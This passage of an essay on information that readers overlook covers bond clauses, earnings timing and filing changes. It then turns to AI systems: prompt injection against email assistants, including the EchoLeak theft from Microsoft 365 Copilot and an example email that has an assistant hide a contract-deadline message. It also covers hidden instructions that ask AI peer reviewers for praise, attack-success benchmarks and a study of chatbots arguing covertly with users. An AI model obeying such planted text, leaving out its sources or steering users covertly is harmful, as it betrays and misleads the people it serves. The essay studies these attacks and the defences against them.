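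Investors may also be right to ignore remote risks. One interviewee said that governments repay mainly to protect their reputations, and that suing one is difficult and expensive. Suppose 200 investors each hold $5 million of a $1 billion bond. The government has a 5% chance of defaulting, and if it does, a particular clause has a 10% chance of costing investors 10% of the bond's value. The expected loss is $500,000 in total but only $2,500 for each investor. If a lawyer would charge $6,000 to read the contract, no single investor should pay for it, even though the group would gain from having one careful reader. A firm like Covenant Review can spread that cost across many clients.

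This calculation explains each investor's behaviour well, but it doesn't make the clause harmless. Investors start reading when default becomes likely, after they have already agreed to the contract. Russia's bonds traded at or above face value until it invaded Ukraine in 2022. People examined the contracts closely only after the invasion, and they found more than half a dozen of the problem wordings.

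Buccola and Hoffman, in *Precedent Terms*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on inattention. They interviewed borrowers, investors and the banks that arrange large loans to heavily indebted companies. These people knew which terms mattered and fought over them, but nobody could say what a small change was worth. For example, a typical contract might limit how much more interest the borrower can offer on later loans without raising the rate on the existing one. A limit of 0.25 percentage points protects lenders better than one of 0.75, but nobody can put a price on the difference, so the two sides argue from the terms of recent deals.

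Because negotiators habitually argue from past deals, bad terms can spread even when everyone reads them. Some lawyers who represent borrowers privately admitted that the terms they win are too generous. An overlooked clause also becomes more valuable to whoever wrote it, because it can serve as a precedent in the next negotiation.

The rival explanations fit different cases. Lawyers kept using the equal-ranking clause after it became famous, fully aware of the danger, so the main obstacles must have been incentives and the difficulty of acting alone. In the Cash America episode, the warning changed what investors knew, but not their deadlines or the banks they dealt with. Their reaction also shows that they had not been indifferent to the risk. The evidence for inattention is therefore strongest for small, recent changes that nobody has publicised. Gulati co-wrote most of the studies, so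 this evidence is less independent than their number suggests.

Investors do sometimes pay attention to contract terms. According to Bloomberg's *Junk-Bond Buyers Are Getting Pushier*, about 32% of the companies that issued high-yield bonds in Europe in 2018 changed their terms to meet investors' demands, almost double the rate in late 2017. BNN Bloomberg reports that in 2025 investors got two borrowers to drop a clause that would have let the owners base their dividends on the company's highest past earnings.

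But people can notice a bad term and still fail to get it removed. GlobalCapital's *Sponsors try to tame net short activists with covenant magic* reports that investors forced the market-research company Kantar and the satellite operator Inmarsat to soften their bond terms. That same autumn, though, the theme-park operator Merlin sold its bonds with terms that analysts called the worst ever.

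## Bad news in company filings and Friday announcements

Investors can act on bad news about a company by selling their shares, without the help from other investors that they usually need to get a bad clause removed from a bond contract. Those sales push the price down, so researchers can use share prices to tell when investors took in the news.

### How a late price move reveals missed news

Suppose a company announces profits that make each of its shares worth $10 more. If every investor reads the announcement and acts on it, the price rises by $10 at once. If many investors miss it, the price rises by less at first, and the rest of the increase comes over the following weeks or months as they learn the news. The fraction of the increase that comes late is a rough measure of investors' inattention.

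DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, put this into a formula. Ignoring interest, the late share of the move is:

b = kμ / (k + σ²(1 − μ))

Here μ is the share of investors who miss the news, σ² is the variance of the news, and k is the uncertainty that remains even for those who read it. Investors who have read the news face less uncertainty, so they trade more heavily and affect the price disproportionately. The share of the price move that comes late is therefore smaller than the share of investors who missed the news. If σ² equals k and 60% of the move comes late, 75% of investors must have missed the news.

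A few well-funded readers might correct a price even if nobody else opened the announcement, so a prompt move doesn't show that most investors were paying attention. A late move can have causes other than inattention, such as investors reading the news but underestimating its importance. DellaVigna and Pollet therefore compared the delay in price moves on days when investors were probably more distracted with the delay on other days.

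### Earnings announced on Fridays

They studied the weekend as a distraction. Their sample contained 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements by US-listed companies from January 1995 to June 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. They measured each surprise as the difference between the announced earnings per share and analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price. They sorted the announcements into 11 groups, from the worst surprises to the best, and calculated how much better shares in the top group did than those in the bottom group.

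| Gap in returns between the best and worst news | Other weekdays | Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of the next trading day | 6.6 percentage points | 5.7 percentage points |
| From then until the 75th trading day | 5.1 percentage points | 9.8 percentage points |
| Share of the response that came late | About 40% | About 60% |

The immediate difference in the table is only marginally significant. Using more of the announcements, DellaVigna and Pollet estimated that the immediate response was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed response 70% stronger. The usual jump in trading after an announcement was also about 8% smaller on Fridays, but this difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for lower trading across the whole market.

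The timing fits the weekend explanation poorly, because most of the extra delayed movement appeared from about 30 trading days after the announcement, not early the next week. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise they missed something until later news makes them look at the company again. Distraction should only delay a response, but the total response was also larger for Friday announcements, at about 15.5 percentage points against 11.7 for other days. This suggests that companies announcing on Fridays differ from the rest.

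### The selection objection

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) tested that possibility in *Are Friday announcements special?* They found weaker responses on Fridays to mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues, as well as to earnings. They then compared Monday-to-Thursday responses for companies that had made a Friday announcement and companies that never had. If the weekend causes the weak response, the responses on those days should be the same for both groups.

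In a post about the research, Vedrashko (2016) reports that companies that made announcements on Fridays got a weaker response than other companies on every weekday, for all five kinds of news. When the researchers looked only at these companies, the response was no different on Fridays than on other days.

An example shows how the original comparison could mislead. Suppose the same surprise moves the shares of Friday announcers by 4% and those of other companies by 6%, whatever the day. If Friday announcers make a quarter of the announcements from Monday to Thursday, the average response on those days is 5.5%. The Friday response of 4% then looks 27% weaker, even though investors were no less attentive on Friday.

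DellaVigna and Pollet had anticipated the problem and repeated their analysis on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. In this group, the immediate response weakened less on Fridays than in the full sample, but the extra delayed response was larger. Differences between companies may therefore explain much of the weaker immediate response without explaining the extra delayed response.

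Researchers still disagree about whether the Friday effect holds for earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, say that after correction the US effect disappears for every kind of announcement except earnings. They found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must generally disclose price-sensitive information as soon as they have it.

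### Whether companies choose quiet moments

Companies may time bad news for Fridays whether or not investors are distracted then. In an earlier version of their study, DellaVigna and Pollet (2005) found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely than others to contain a negative surprise. Their model predicts this pattern when managers care about the current share price. Managers who care only about the long-run price would gain nothing from this timing, because the price eventually reflects the news.

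deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, examined more than 120,000 announcements and measured attention directly instead of inferring it from prices. They counted news articles, Google searches and downloads of the company's filing, and timed how quickly analysts updated their forecasts.

| Measure | After trading hours | Busiest days for announcements, compared with the slowest |
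|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% lower | 12% lower |
| Speed of analysts' updates | 7% lower | 4% lower |
| Downloads of the filing | 19% lower | 30% lower |
| Google searches | No change | 2% lower |
| Earnings relative to forecasts | 70% lower | 100% lower |

Companies tended to release worse news when fewer people were paying attention. They could plan this because 88% of them set the date only after the quarter had ended, when most of them probably knew their results. In a given year, 82% of companies changed the weekday of their announcement at least once. Most of these changes probably had innocent causes, such as executives' schedules, so a strategic change would not stand out.

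Earnings surprises were 190% lower on Fridays than on other weekdays, but attention was generally no lower. Share prices fell when a company scheduled an announcement for a Friday, apparently because investors expected bad news. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers either wrongly believe attention is lower on Fridays or have some other reason for choosing them. If managers are trying to hide news on Fridays, investors may have learned to watch for it, and a channel can stop being useful to an adversary once it becomes known for hiding things.

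The time of day may matter more than the weekday. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* that companies release their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. They made these announcements later in the evening than on other days and were less likely to hold a conference call where investors could ask questions. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news, and the share price drifted further than after announcements at any other time.

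The insider trading is the most telling detail because it suggests that people inside the company expected the price to keep moving. But it doesn't show that the Friday evening release caused the delay. Companies that announce then may have prices that adjust slowly at any time.

Managers can also benefit from announcing bad news at a quiet time even if the share price adjusts at once, because less media coverage helps their reputation, as deHaan points out in a Stanford article about the research (Simmons, 2014, *Ed deHaan*). Moving an announcement is easy, so it is worth trying even when it will probably fail. This failed for the discount company Groupon. After the market closed on a Friday in March 2012, Groupon revised its results to show a bigger loss, and its shares were down 9% within an hour.

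Managers may also have an innocent reason to announce complicated bad news in the evening, since it gives investors time to read the details before trading resumes. The studies show that bad news and quiet periods are correlated, but they can't establish the motive behind any one announcement.

### New wording in repetitive filings

A company's regular filings can go unread even when the company doesn't try to release them at a quiet time. US public companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports, called 10-Qs. Most of the text is boilerplate that managers copy from earlier reports with small edits, so someone who read last year's report has good reason to skim this year's.

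In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) used the complete history of these filings to test whether investors miss the exceptions. They compared each company's reports over time and separated companies that had changed their wording ("changers") from those that had largely kept it ("nonchangers").

A common way to score the similarity of two documents is to divide the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Suppose last year's report said "We expect no material losses from pending lawsuits" and this year's omits "no". The sentences share seven of eight words, so they score 88%, although the meaning has reversed. The score measures how much the wording changed, not whether the change is good or bad. It works best for substantial rewrites, and deleting two words, as lawyers did in the bond default clause, would barely lower it.

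An investor could have bought shares in companies that left their filings largely unchanged and bet against companies that changed them. The most successful version of this strategy would have earned 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what the portfolio's exposure to common risks would explain. The changes also predicted companies' later earnings, profitability, news and bankruptcies. According to Sun, who tested the strategy for a student trading group, rewrites of the risk factors and of management's discussion of the results were especially informative.

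Cohen and colleagues found no price reaction when companies published the filings, and investors responded only later. The Friday studies, by contrast, found a response that was somewhat weaker than usual. Higher risk is unlikely to explain the returns of companies that changed their filings, because investors normally demand higher returns for holding risky shares and these companies' returns were lower.

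These results are better evidence than the Friday effect that a market can overlook public information. An investor could have read a new paragraph about lawsuits and judged it routine, so the results don't prove that nobody read the changes. They also don't show that companies were hiding anything, because companies have to disclose important new risks and normally do so by adding a paragraph to the risk section.

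### Whether machine reading has shortened the delay

Software can compare two annual reports in seconds, and Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that investors now use AI models for this. If enough of them act on what they find, the profits described in *Lazy Prices* should shrink. In Sun's test, which covered January 2020 to June 2026, the strategy still earned a higher return for its risk than a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index. That doesn't show whether the changes in wording produced the return, or whether their effect has shrunk.

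*Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 4.57 million AI-labeled news articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. The delay at first appears to have vanished. Over the six trading days ending on the day earnings news appeared, shares moved 1.41% in the direction of the news, and 20 trading days later the total move was slightly smaller.

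But stocks with neutral news also trailed the researchers' market benchmark, by 0.34% to 0.92% over the following month, depending on company size. Most of the news with a clear direction was good, so this general shortfall made its effect seem to fade. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues subtracted the shortfall, prices kept drifting in the direction of earnings and dividend news for weeks. The delay therefore still exists now that machines read the news, but the study has no comparable period before 2023 to show whether it has become shorter.

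AI may also change which information investors neglect. Huang and You (2026) found that mutual funds that adopted AI gathered more information about companies' near-term prospects and less about their long-term ones. Share prices became more informative about near-term earnings but less so about the long term. Investors could easily overlook a new paragraph in the risk section that hints at trouble several years away.

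An AI model can also find a fact without using it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted a specific risk, such as the size of a legal settlement, into each of a set of filings from 12 US companies. They asked AI models for an investment judgement, then replaced the risk with neutral text of the same length and asked again. The difference between the two judgements showed how much influence the risk had. They repeated this while increasing the unrelated text around the risk from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

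In the shortest version, the risk raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. At some length between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text. When Liu and Liu asked the same model about the risk directly, it still gave the right facts for all 12 companies, even at 128,000 tokens. They found the same pattern with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. The largest freely downloadable model they tested did better, with an effect of 3.4 percentage points at full length.

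An investor who checks an AI analyst by asking it factual questions could therefore be reassured by correct answers even though its recommendations ignore those facts. Neither longer reasoning nor repeating the passage word for word near the end fixed the problem. Having the model summarise the filing in pieces made it worse, because the summaries left out the risk.

Putting a short, structured statement of the relevant facts immediately before the request for a judgement worked. It raised the risk's influence to 8.5 percentage points in the full-length filing, well over twice its influence in the shortest filing. The model may now give the highlighted risk too much weight, and someone still has to decide which kinds of facts to highlight.

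### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies have for years adapted the language of their filings to the software that reads them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, estimated machine readership partly from how often computers downloaded a company's filings. Companies with more machine readers avoided words that algorithms score as negative.

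The timing supports a causal link between machine readership and word choice. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in a financial context, which software could use to score filings. Cao and colleagues compared companies' use of these words with their use of words that are negative only in dictionaries for human readers. They found that after the list appeared, companies with many machine readers cut back on the listed words relative to the others. The change was stronger among companies that needed to raise money or faced less risk of a lawsuit.

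Companies can change a filing's tone by avoiding negative words, and they may also be able to affect whether an AI model uses a fact at all. Bloomberg Government reports that some are drafting filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article names no companies, and its most concrete evidence is a classroom exercise. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students rearrange the paragraphs of an annual report, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from AI. Some models give less weight to the middle of a document, so a writer can put bad news there. Other students then try to undo the bias.

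The exercise shows that the trick can work, though not how often companies use it. But before publishing a filing, a company can test different arrangements of it on the same commercial models that investors use and see which one produces the most favorable recommendation. It could never test the filing on human readers so easily.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, wants them shorter and is considering cutting back the required risk disclosures. Levy argues that AI makes length increasingly irrelevant, but Liu and Liu's results suggest that it still matters, because the same risk affected the main model's judgement in a short filing and had no detectable effect in a long one. However, cutting the risk section would remove some of the text where *Lazy Prices* found that changes predicted trouble, so it would matter a great deal which parts the regulator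 removed.

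## Emails and documents that AI assistants read and people skip

An AI model that reads an annual report for an investor can give bad advice, but the investor still decides what to buy. Many AI office assistants can also act for their users, for example by sorting mail, drafting replies or looking up files. They read a lot of text that their users never see.

Suppose someone gets 100 emails a day, opens 40 and reads 10 to the end. The 60 unopened emails are mostly newsletters, receipts and automatic notices. In the emails they open, they skip the legal footer and the copies of older messages underneath. When they ask an AI assistant what needs their attention, it may process all 100 emails from top to bottom. It may also receive text that the formatting hides from people, such as white letters on a white background.

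Anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to an AI assistant that has permission to open the user's files and change the mailbox. The assistant can act on that text even if the user never sees it.

### Why models mistake content for instructions

A *prompt injection* is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow someone other than its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

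Reading the summary more carefully would not help, because everything in it may be true. The user would have to go through the mailbox themselves, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do. Most such systems log their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, which makes them another low-attention channel.

Models are vulnerable because the user's request and the contents of the mailbox both reach them as text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with older attacks on databases, in which someone enters a command where the program expects data. A programmer can block many of those by enforcing a format, such as allowing only digits in a phone number field. An email can contain any sentence, so no format separates safe emails from dangerous ones.

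An AI assistant can't be useful if it ignores every instruction it finds in an email. If a client writes "please copy in my accountant" and the user tells the assistant to reply, it should copy in the accountant. If the client asks for copies of other clients' contracts, the assistant should stop and check with the user. Both are polite requests from the same sender, and the difference is whether the user would agree to them. The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code made most of its mistakes on similar questions about what the user would agree to.

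### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to a user. Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's email and office software, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. It could read any email or file that its user could open, so the attack put an organisation's internal documents and messages at risk.

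The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack took effect when they later asked Copilot about their work and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material. The email looked like normal business correspondence and had no malicious attachment. The attack got past all of Copilot's safeguards, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection. Copilot's answer did not mention the email.

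Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its research on June 11, 2025, under the name EchoLeak, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. The only known extraction was the researchers' own demonstration, so the case shows that such theft was possible but not how often criminals attempt it. An employee might have found the email odd if they had read it, but they had no particular reason to, and they could have used Copilot safely for months before it arrived.

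### Instructions to AI reviewers in research manuscripts

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's manuscripts, and some reviewers give the manuscript to a chatbot instead of reading it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

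Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found one more, for a total of 18. Most of the instructions asked for praise or a recommendation to accept the paper. Three were more elaborate and listed strengths for the review to emphasise and trivial weaknesses for it to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites, but the true number is probably higher, because authors could easily add such text to the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

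The authors wrote the instructions in white or microscopic text, so this is strictly a case of hidden content, not skipped content. A conscientious reviewer would also have missed the instructions, but would not have been affected by them. The authors were exploiting reviewers who had stopped reading the papers, since the instructions could influence only a review that an AI model helped to write.

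One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the manuscript. Others defended it as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. Lin rejects this defence because someone who only wanted to expose AI use could have asked for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 instructions would have benefited the authors. Several were nearly identical, though, so Lin suspects some authors copied the idea without much thought.

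It isn't clear that the hidden instructions worked. Collu and colleagues (2025) tested one on a language model in *Publish to Perish*. The model still listed weaknesses despite being told not to, and it would have rated the paper highly without the instruction. In Lin's own tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The user's request may explain some of the difference, since a request for criticism gives the model a clear reason to disregard text that asks for praise.

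Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. A conference can hardly ban good writing tuned to an AI reviewer in the way it can ban concealed instructions.

### How conferences responded

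In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, compared this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. Authors therefore could not excuse a hidden prompt on the grounds that reviewers were forbidden to use AI. The conference did accept hidden prompts that only detect AI use.

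The following year ICML used such prompts itself. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by chance. They then searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each match.

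They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people and rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers. The rate must have been higher among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, since the total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use. The method also missed anyone who rewrote the AI's text or whose model didn't follow the instruction. News of the hidden instructions was public for almost the entire review period, which makes the number caught more surprising.

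The hidden instruction was a seeded test item for reviewers. They could not see the instruction, but each could see the two phrases it produced in the review they submitted under their own responsibility. They either didn't read the review closely or noticed nothing strange.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted the method later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the conference, saw the instructions because he sometimes converts papers to a different file format. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Auer assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the first paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper.

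Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. Both may be right, but Auer's mistaken rejection is a more concrete problem. Organisers who plant test items need a way to avoid blaming innocent people. The NeurIPS organisers had to write individually to reviewers who noticed the text.

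### How well current models resist

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest public test of prompt injection, a three-week competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 AI models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. Participants put their attacks in places that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a comment in a program or an advertisement at the side of a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and leave no clue in its final answer.

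Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. These models are no longer the newest.

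Even a 0.5% success rate would matter in email, because messages cost almost nothing to send. If each message succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if the messages resembled each other, because their outcomes would not be independent. However, an attacker can practise on the same commercial model before sending anything. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

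An attacker doesn't necessarily need to know which model the target uses. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* reports on a retest of 2,679 successful attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones.

Newer models do much better. In July 2026 Anthropic had Trajectory Labs test its models and GPT-5.6 Sol, from its competitor OpenAI. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs tested each model with and without an automated check on its actions.

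| Model | With an automated check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded against each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (42 of 720) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The last column shows that the check added very little to the Claude models' own resistance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the check stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

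Anthropic paid for the test and published it to promote its own product. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before publication. The test used coding agents, so it is only indirect evidence about email assistants. The 720 attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different scenarios would be. If none of 72 randomly chosen scenarios succeeds, up to about 4% of such scenarios could still succeed within ten tries, at the usual 95% confidence level.

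Adversaries, however, can tailor their attacks to a system. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later designed an attack for this system and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Rehberger could study the defence first, whereas a test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance to those attacks.

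In tests of web browsing, no prompt-injection attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes.

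But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks because it sells protection against them, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting few.

These success rates are lower than those found for ICML. Shortly before the conference's 2026 submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed the hidden instructions in papers more than 80% of the time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that those instructions were harmless. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger but still follow an instruction in a document to include an odd phrase in a review.

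Many useful attacks on an overseer fall between those two extremes. Leaving one email out of a summary or describing a weak paper kindly is not obviously dangerous, and a test that counts only irreversible harm would not record it. The near-zero results are good evidence that attackers now find it difficult to make the best models leak data or move money, but much weaker evidence that a summary is complete and fair.

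### Screening, limits and showing sources

Developers can screen material before the model uses it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic scans web pages, files and other outside content for attempts to hijack the model and, if it finds one, adds a warning to what the model reads. For manuscripts, Lin proposes comparing the text extracted from the file with the text that software reads from an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to people.

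Lin's method would reliably catch white text, but it would miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which looked like normal correspondence. Software that screens for suspicious wording has the same difficulty as the model, because legitimate emails often contain requests too. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text as material whose instructions the model should not follow. This should help, but the model could still ignore the label.

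A second defence is to limit what the assistant can do once it has read text from an outsider. To leak data, an assistant needs to read the attacker's message, have access to something private and have a way to send it out. Removing any one of these stops the leak, even if nobody recognises the attack. Anthropic has done this for one kind of action by designing its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

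Such limits resemble the fixed dose limit that would have stopped the overdose in San Francisco, and like it, they block some legitimate work. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. That restriction prevents a stranger's email from tricking the assistant, but it also stops the assistant from telling a salesperson what a customer asked for. Companies could keep more of the benefit by letting the assistant read the customer's email and draft an answer, but not search other files or send anything in the same task.

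Several defences together may protect less than their separate results suggest, because they can all miss the same attack, just as two radiologists can miss the same cancer on a mammogram. EchoLeak used one email designed to get past every safeguard in turn, and a determined attacker would do the same.

Showing users what the assistant has read could help with the subtler attacks that the other defences let through. The software, not the model, has to produce this record, because a successful injection can make the model leave its source out of the answer, as EchoLeak did. But users would soon stop reading a list of 100 emails under every summary.

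A shorter display tied to the decision would probably work better. If an assistant prepares a payment, the screen could show the sentence that supplied the account number, with the sender's address beside it. Under a summary, it could list only the emails that the assistant had marked as read, moved or deleted. A user who saw the contract deadline there could catch the attack in Dziemian and colleagues' example. They would still miss an email that the assistant had left out of the summary but had not marked as read, moved or deleted.

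### Whether overlooked content sways people

All these attacks work through software. An attacker might also hope to influence the user's opinions by getting an assistant to slip arguments into its everyday answers. The user would have to read the arguments to be persuaded by them, but might not notice that somebody is trying to persuade them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

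The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the covert effect could well be zero. Even at the top of that margin, it would be only a third as large as the open conversation's.

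Some of the gap may come from how much persuasion people were exposed to. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, whereas the open conversation was entirely about persuasion. The open conversation also came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade. But an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed in ordinary use would have just as few opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people into openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

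The participants read what the chatbot wrote, so the experiment tested whether people are swayed by an intention they don't notice. It can't show what happens when they skip the content. It does suggest that an adversary has more to gain from getting an assistant to act than from getting it to argue. Eight weeks of covert argument barely changed anyone's opinion, while an attack like EchoLeak needs a user to ask the assistant only one question at the wrong moment.

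## Software changes that reviewers do not open

Computers ran code that nobody had read long before AI assistants began acting on unread emails. A change to a widely used program reaches everyone who installs the next version, so approving one affects far more computers than approving an AI agent's command, which allows one action on one computer. The maintainers of most software projects therefore want a second person to read a change before they accept it.

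Programmers check one another's changes in a process called *code review*. On GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, a contributor opens a pull request that lists every changed file and marks the lines added and removed. A reviewer can comment, ask for corrections or approve. A *maintainer*, someone with authority over the project, then merges the change into the shared code.

Much of this reviewing is light. Human reviewers commented on only 12% of the 219,476 pull requests in *First Come First Served* (2022), which covers 138 popular Java projects. A comment is also weak evidence that the reviewer looked for harm. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to maintain but did not affect its behavior.

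### What reviewers pass over

Some material gets even less attention. *Test data* are sample files that a project uses to check its program. The test data for a compression program must include damaged files, which look like gibberish to a person, to confirm that the program rejects them. *Generated files*, which software writes, can run to thousands of lines that no human chose. A *dependency list* names the outside packages that a project relies on, so a reviewer who approves one new version number may be accepting thousands of lines of code that the pull request doesn't show. A *release archive*, the bundle that users download, usually isn't in a pull request because a maintainer assembles it afterwards.

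Researchers have studied this neglect most closely in test files. In the Java projects, the odds that a test file received any comment were about half those of other files, after adjusting for file length and position. An earlier study of more than 300,000 reviews found that test files were as prone to defects as other code, but reviewers discussed them less when both appeared in the same change.

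*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study on six large projects, comparing the periods before and after each project began running automatic checks on GitHub. Discussion of tests dropped sharply, and the median level of comment on them fell to zero. Reviewers may have taken a passing check as a reason not to read the test, which would be a form of automation bias. But a passing check doesn't show that the test is good, or that the test files contain only tests.

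Programmers who use dependencies rely on other people to review the code. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public collections. About half of the updates (52.5%) had been only partly reviewed, and just 9% of the packages had every update fully reviewed. The researchers looked for evidence of review on GitHub, so they would have missed reviews that happened elsewhere. Still, a programmer who accepts an update without reading it, assuming that somebody has checked it, is much like a customer who accepts a software licence unread.

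### Longer changes and later files

In *First Come First Served*, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a software change with two planted defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers randomly assigned which of the two files each person saw first. One defect was a mishandled unusual case, which 34 of 56 people (61%) found when its file came first and 18 of 50 (36%) found when its file came last. For the other defect, a missing instruction, the difference was smaller (52% against 43%) and could be due to chance.

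Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so the order that shapes reviewers' attention is unrelated to risk.

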